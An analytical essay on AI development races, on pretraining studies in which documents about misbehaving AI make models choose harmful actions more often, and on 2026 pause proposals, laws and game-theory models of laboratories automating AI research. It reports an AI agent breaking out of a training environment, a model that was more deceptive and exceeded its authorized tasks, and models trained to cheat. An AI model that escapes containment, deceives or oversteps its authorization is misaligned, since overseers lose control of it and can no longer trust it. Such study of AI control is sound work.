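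Researchers could also compare organizations that had the same evidence but different beliefs. Google invented the transformer and had far more computing power than OpenAI, but OpenAI's leaders expected AGI and bet sooner on making language models as large as possible. If other organizations that expected AGI also acted earlier than skeptical ones with similar resources, that would suggest that the story affected the timing. A third comparison would look at when investors act. In some weeks they read a striking essay but see no technical news, and in others they see a strong new model released without predictions about where it will lead. If they changed their investments only in the second kind of week, the story would matter much less than its critics think.

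In the cases so far, belief in AGI probably mattered a good deal to who started early and which companies exist, while results and revenue probably explain most of the later spending. Without the idea of a singularity, somebody would probably still have built large language models, perhaps a few years later and with less talk of superintelligence.

### Warnings as part of the same story

Good's argument can frighten people as easily as excite them. The Singularity Institute, whose summit helped DeepMind find its first investor, later became MIRI. It now wants governments to be able to halt AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Musk signed it, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

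Some critics think the warnings help the industry. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that institutes with corporate leanings spread speculation about AI's dangers to the benefit of AI companies. Warning that a product might end the world does make it sound powerful. But Grba offers little evidence about what the warnings have caused, and the claim is implausible when applied to people who want a ban. OpenAI's founding is better evidence that a warning can backfire.

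A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. Before 2000, programmers warned that many computers would misread the new date, companies spent years fixing their software, and little went wrong. Some people then concluded that the danger had been imaginary. If governments slow AI down because they fear an intelligence explosion, and none occurs, that alone won't show whether the fear was justified.

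### Stories in the training data

Language models learn from text people wrote, including novels about rebellious machines and essays about how superintelligence could go wrong. Stories might therefore affect AI by teaching a model how an AI is supposed to behave, even if they persuade no investor or official. Researchers can test this by training the same model several times and changing only the stories, whereas they can't rerun history to test how stories influenced people.

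In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained several models that were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained one model on ordinary data and another on data with text about AI filtered out. For others, they added artificial documents in which AI systems either misbehaved or behaved well. They then described situations to each model and had it choose between an acceptable action and a harmful or deceptive one.

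The model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised this to about half, filtering out text about AI lowered it to about a third, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. The differences shrank but didn't disappear after the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic had found something similar on a narrower question. They trained a model on documents that described Claude as inclined to cheat on its tasks but gave no examples of how, and the model cheated more. Further training, of the kind companies use before releasing a model, removed the most serious cheating.

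These experiments are much better evidence of cause and effect than any of the historical cases, because the researchers controlled what the models read. They are weaker evidence about the systems people use. Picking an answer in a described situation is easier than behaving well during days of independent work, and a far larger model with more thorough training may respond differently. The added documents also dealt with situations like those in the test, whereas most writing about the singularity doesn't.

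Adding bad examples made the small models only slightly worse, and adding good examples helped more than removing text about AI did. Companies that worry about the influence of stories about dangerous AI can therefore give their models more descriptions of machines that behave well, which is easier than asking people to stop writing such stories.

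## Whether people can still slow or redirect self-improving AI

The fact that people make AI doesn't guarantee that they can make it differently or stop making it, because people can start a process and then find that they can't end it. The machines might resist, for instance by hiding what they are doing. Or they might do exactly as they are told, while the people in charge find that each of them has too much to lose by stopping. This second kind of failure doesn't require very advanced AI, and it has happened with earlier technologies.

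### How competition removes options

In a 2015 article on technological determinism, the political scientist Allan Dafoe explained how a technology can escape human choice even though people decide every step. He thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, mainly because they look at different scales. People in a single laboratory or ministry argue, choose and change their minds, but the results vary much less across many countries and several decades, which Dafoe attributes to economic and military competition.

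Suppose several countries could adopt a new weapon, but all of them would prefer that nobody did. One adopts it anyway, out of ambition or fear. The others can copy it or risk defeat. After a few rounds, most countries that still have any influence have adopted the weapon. Companies face the same choice, except that they risk bankruptcy rather than conquest. The result may be one that nobody wanted, even though people made the decision at every step.

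Japan's history shows how much a country's ability to hold back a technology depends on competition from other countries. Japan made large numbers of good guns around 1600. The Tokugawa shoguns then restricted gun making and kept most foreigners out, and the country's weapons changed little for two centuries. Historians disagree about how deliberate this was. In 1853 American warships arrived that Japan couldn't have fought off, and within a few decades it had a modern army.

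Dafoe's mechanism also helps explain why social groups had so much influence over the bicycle. They could argue for years about what it was for because choosing the wrong design would not make a country lose a war.

The argument shows that refusing a technology alone puts a competitor at a disadvantage, but not that competitors can't refuse it together. It also applies only to technologies that give their users an advantage. A laboratory that loses control of its own system may gain nothing over its rivals, so whether the argument applies to automated AI research depends largely on how dangerous that research is to the people who start it.

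### A game with two laboratories

At an October 2026 event on self-improving AI run by FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, attendees disagreed about whether the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who attended the event, works out when this description fits.

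Each of two laboratories decides whether to start fully automated AI research. Starting is worth 1 to the laboratory that does it and causes an expected damage of *r* to both. If neither starts, both get 0. Suppose first that the risks add up, so that two laboratories cause twice as much damage as one:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2*r* each | A gets 1 − *r*, B gets −*r* |
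| A holds back | A gets −*r*, B gets 1 − *r* | 0 each |

Laboratory A changes its own result by 1 − *r* if it starts, whatever laboratory B does. Each laboratory therefore does better to start if *r* is below 1 and to hold back if *r* is above 1. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is a loss when *r* is above ½. The laboratories therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between ½ and 1. At *r* = ¾, each improves its own result by ¼ by starting, but each ends up with −½ when both start.

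The risks may not add up, however. If automated research either always ends in disaster or never does, a second attempt adds no danger, and the damage is *r* whether one laboratory starts or both do. This changes the outcome:

| Damage *r* | If risks add up | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | Both start and gain | Both start and gain |
| ¾ | Both start and lose | Both start and gain |
| 1½ | Neither starts | Stable if neither starts, and also if both do |

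In the last case, neither laboratory wants to go first. But once one has started, the other faces the same danger whether or not it joins in, so it might as well have the benefit. Conitzer compares them to neighbors who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Each lights candles because the other does, although neither would if they lived there alone. He thinks people could get into this position gradually, by lighting tiny candles for years until the shops sell only huge ones.

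A laboratory in that position has to guess what its rival will do. With *r* = 1½, it gets −½ if it starts. If it holds back, it gets 0 when the rival also holds back and −1½ when the rival starts. Holding back is the better choice as long as the chance of the rival starting is below one in three. With *r* = 10, that threshold rises to nine in ten, so laboratories that agree the danger is enormous need very little trust in each other to hold back.

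They may not agree, though. A laboratory that puts *r* at ¼ will start regardless, and if the risks aren't additive, a rival that puts *r* at 10 then does better by joining in. At the FAR.AI event, Conitzer's group tried to list conditions that would make automated research acceptable. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the members were imagining different outcomes, and that nobody yet has a clear way to think about which is likely.

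Conitzer suspects the truth lies between his two extremes. If a second laboratory adds half as much damage as the first, *r* must be above 2 for holding back to be a laboratory's best choice regardless of what its rival does.

Competition makes restraint harder still, because a laboratory that holds back may lose customers and staff to a rival that goes ahead. Suppose this loss is 1. At *r* = 1½, even if the risks add up, a laboratory whose rival goes ahead gets −2½ by holding back and −2 by joining the race. Restraint by both laboratories is still stable, but a race between them is stable too.

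In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, trust isn't enough, because each laboratory would start even if it were certain that the other wouldn't. Somebody has to change the payoffs, and at *r* = ¾ an expected penalty of more than ¼ would be enough. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the actual penalty would have to exceed ½, or half of what the laboratory hoped to gain.

People may race even when they endanger only themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyzes a game in which a disaster wipes out a careless player's winnings but doesn't affect a careful rival's. Two careful players expect 59 points each, but a careful player facing a careless one expects only 5.4. If players must always be careful or always careless, mutual carelessness is stable until the maximum risk of disaster reaches about 92%, and mutual care becomes stable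 at about 52%. Between those levels, the result depends on what each player expects of the other.

### Decisions and proposals in 2026

The clearest evidence that people can still steer AI development comes from decisions that put a company at a disadvantage. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment. The company says it did so "at a real competitive cost." It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.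 The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

A company can still refuse to release a finished product. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the episode is better evidence that people can redirect AI development than that they can slow it for long.

Many people in the industry want to slow self-improving AI. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the frontier*. Constantin reports 1,134 signatories and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports 1,386, presumably because people kept signing. In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He had hoped companies would compete on safety, in what he called a "race to the top," but had become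 convinced this wasn't enough. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

Amodei doesn't want to stop AI development altogether. He argues that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. The second reason is an example of the mechanism Dafoe describes, and Amodei, who runs an AI company, is subject to it himself.

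On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They argue that companies need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind. Shared rules are the right remedy if the companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

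OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little harsh, since OpenAI presents the document as a starting point, but without inspection or a penalty the proposal doesn't change the laboratories' incentives. It could still help if the laboratories mainly need a reason to expect restraint from each other.

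### What to limit

Setting a limit also requires something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower number is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than counting computing power, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

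On December 4, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the equivalent figures for his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he opposes a limit on perplexity. Perplexity is measured after a model's first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan argues that a limit would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. The objection is serious because reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics.

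Two rival companies published previously secret figures within about two weeks of each other. Each now knows more about the other, which makes an agreement to slow down easier to reach and check, though they haven't made one.

### Laws and votes

State laws are binding, but they don't limit how capable AI systems can become. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarizes three of them. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and requires them to report such incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that it will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

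A developer can comply with all three laws and still automate its research as fast as it likes. In New York, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which OpenAI and Anthropic together earn in about five minutes. These fines are far too small to prevent a race, and nobody designed them to. The laws are more useful for making information public, and if a legislature later set a limit, auditors could check compliance with it.

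Voters have tried to limit data centers. On November 3, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about them, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents were mostly concerned about utility bills, water use and air pollution, so the results are weak evidence of what people think of self-improving AI. A company can often build in another town, but if enough towns refuse, computing power will become scarcer and more expensive, and AI progress could slow whatever the voters' reasons.

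### The race goes on

AI leaders called for a slowdown while their companies continued to automate research. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) notes that within a week of the leaders' call, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research. Anthropic defines leading a task as being able to complete most of it from a general instruction, with people still supervising.

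These actions are consistent if Amodei wants every company to slow down but won't do it alone. We would also expect them from someone who wanted credit for caution without giving anything up. The evidence so far doesn't clearly favor either explanation, though publishing the figures makes it easier to notice whether Anthropic changes course.

The number of competitors is growing too. Conitzer lists four young companies working on self-improvement: Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. An agreement between two laboratories is less useful if a third can overtake both, and founders whose companies depend on self-improvement are unlikely to rate the danger as very high. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives."

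Companies that discuss a slowdown also face a legal risk. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

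Companies that agree with each other to develop AI more slowly risk breaking antitrust law, because such an agreement resembles one to sell less of a product, which usually harms customers. Obeying a government limit would be much less risky. In September, Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards among countries, but no law or treaty in force limits how capable a model may be or how much of its own research a company may automate.

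### Two weapons in one negotiation

The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting nuclear weapons in 1969. They had to consider two new technologies: antiballistic missiles, which would shoot down incoming warheads, and multiple warheads, which let one missile strike several targets. The rivals, negotiators and military pressures were the same in both cases, but the results were very different.

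In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that allowed each of them only two antimissile sites, later reduced to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. They never agreed to ban multiple warheads. The Americans deployed them in 1970 and the Soviets followed within about five years, which made the Americans worry about the safety of their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had been President Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about where multiple warheads would lead.

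Countries expected to gain less from antimissile systems than from multiple warheads. Many experts doubted that antimissile systems would work, since an enemy could overwhelm them by adding warheads, which cost less than the defenses. Multiple warheads were cheap and effective, and the Americans were reluctant to give up their lead in them.

Antimissile systems were also easier for a rival to check than missiles with multiple warheads. They needed huge radars, which took years to build and which satellites could photograph, but nobody could count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone from space. Each side could observe the other's flight tests, so a ban on testing multiple warheads might have worked if the two sides had agreed on it early enough. The Americans began testing in 1968, before the talks opened.

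A separate agreement in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. Kaplan objects that limiting perplexity would have the same effect, because companies that can't improve one stage of training will put more effort into another.

Automated AI research currently looks more like the multiple warhead. Companies expect large gains from it, some are already ahead, and the important advances are methods that can be stored on a laptop. The large data centers are more like the radars. Conitzer asked a commercial AI system to train a new language model from scratch. It did so after a single general request, but the model was poor, largely because he had so little computing power. Governments could therefore limit AI by monitoring data centers, but they would have to keep tightening the limit as companies learned to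 do more with the same chips.

AI differs from both weapons in one way that favors restraint. A country that built extra warheads didn't have to fear that they would escape. If AI developers came to believe that automated research was likely to get out of their control, they would have a selfish reason to hold back, and the game suggests they would then need much less trust in their rivals.

### What would show that people no longer set the pace

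Rapid progress in AI isn't by itself evidence that people can no longer slow it, because hardly anyone has seriously tried to slow the whole industry. A failed pause by one company wouldn't prove much either, since its rivals would carry on.

A better test would be an agreement that covered all the leading developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic expects its own numbers to change if companies coordinate to slow down, and it plans to let outside evaluators check them. If the numbers didn't change after companies signed an agreement, investigators would need to find out why. If managers were secretly cheating, people would still be making the decisions, but competition would determine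 what they decided.

Oversight can also become a formality. Conitzer gives the example of a judge who rarely overrules a computer that labels defendants "high-risk" without any clear explanation. People supervising AI research could similarly approve every experiment because they no longer understand the proposals. A company could test for this by slipping in proposals it knows are dangerous and counting how many the reviewers reject. Some researchers hope that AI will take over the safety work too. Conitzer replies that if people automate all of it, building that system will be the last safety work they do, and he doubts they would do it well.

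Another test is whether the self-improvement loop can keep accelerating without more chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it can't yet, so the people who control the supply of both still have a great deal of influence over the pace. They would have lost much of that influence if a company's progress kept accelerating for a year or two while its supply stayed fixed, though they could still cut off the chips and power already in use.

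The clearest sign that people can no longer slow or redirect self-improving AI would be research that continued after everyone responsible had tried to carry out an order to stop. Nothing like that has happened to the industry as a whole. The signs of Dafoe's mechanism, competition, would be less dramatic. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI now say that AI needs a slower pace or firm limits, and both companies are automating their research. If they and their main rivals are still saying so in several years, and governments are willing to help but no limit is in force, that will be strong evidence that competition is setting the pace.
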